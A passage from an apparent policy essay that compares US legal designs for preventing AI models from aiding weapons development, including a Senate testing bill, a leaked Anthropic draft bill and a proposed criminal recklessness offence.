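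A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, sounds stricter. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or release it as open source, unless the developer took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that officials would attack models with techniques at least as strong as those they expected from real users. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. However, the ban on deployment wouldn't by itself stop a developer that took part in the tests from releasing a model that did badly. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so it is a poor match for a treaty of unlimited duration.

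NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects to outside scrutiny of this kind. It said the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups quoted in the same article favoured the draft, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that at least one group thought it did too little.

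Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would prevent a public release standard. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could never define a safe model or set standards for evaluators, who would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

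To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dangers listed in the draft are bioweapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. If so, the government could not use this power against a model that helped people make nerve agents.

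One reason to involve courts is that the administration has already made Anthropic suspend a model without any clear legal procedure, and a company may reasonably fear that officials will use safety powers to punish it. But a published standard would also protect companies from arbitrary treatment, and it would apply before release. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

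A release standard would burden researchers mainly through delay and the cost of testing. An agency could reduce both by testing only tools that look dangerous. In the study of 57 advanced biological tools, 13 had high potential for misuse, so a standard limited to tools like those would exempt the other 44. The agency would need enough biologists to classify the tools, and would have to repeat the classification as tools improved.

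### A separate criminal law

The third design follows the chemical weapons treaty most closely. A criminal statute would forbid weapons assistance by anyone, using a model of any size, while the frontier AI laws would produce much of the evidence.

US law already punishes deliberate help with weapons of mass destruction, not only chemical ones. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to teach someone to make such a weapon while intending that they use it in a violent federal crime, or knowing that they plan to. A new offence would add recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and unjustifiably ignoring it. It would cover a company that releases a model knowing that it helps people make a toxin, even if the company doesn't know who those people are.

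Frontier AI laws would help prosecutors most in proving what a company knew. Suppose a developer's own trial finds that its model raises novices' success rate at making a toxin from 10% to 25%, and the company releases the model without filters. Its risk assessment, which SB 53 requires it to summarise publicly, would be strong evidence of recklessness. An Illinois auditor might also have seen the full results.

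But this creates an incentive not to run the trial. Arnold and Llerena worry that companies will assess less if assessments trigger duties, and that concern is much stronger when an assessment could send someone to prison. The frontier AI law would therefore have to require specific tests, as the EU Code largely does, and the criminal law would have to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Reports would also have to reach federal prosecutors, and California's law doesn't clearly allow that for summaries of internal use.

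Violations would remain hard to detect where the frontier AI laws don't apply. It would be a crime to recklessly release a small biology model that helped people make weapons, but no one would have to test the model or tell the government it existed. Police would usually learn of it only after something had gone wrong.

Most honest researchers would have little to fear from a law that punished only knowing or reckless conduct, especially if it exempted medical and defensive work, as the 1998 chemical weapons act does. But the threat of prison can also discourage people the law is not meant to punish. A university group that had built a protein design tool might keep it private because a prosecutor could disagree that the risk was small. A government could offer to review such tools before publication and let approval serve as a defence in court. In the United States, developers might also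 challenge the law as a restriction on free speech, particularly if it punished them for publishing weights or scientific information.

This design has less organised support than the other two, and the leading federal bills don't adopt it. The FRONTIER Act reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations of emergency orders. The red lines campaign's call for severe penalties suggests criminal law, but SB 53's supporters worked to rule out new liability, so a new crime would probably meet considerable resistance.

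A criminal law would also need a clearer definition of the offence than the other designs, because courts read vague criminal statutes narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in Carol Anne Bond's case. A jury could hardly decide whether a model's help was "meaningful" without a standard to apply. If a public authority had already set a limit on uplift, prosecutors could show that the developer knew its model exceeded the limit and released it anyway.
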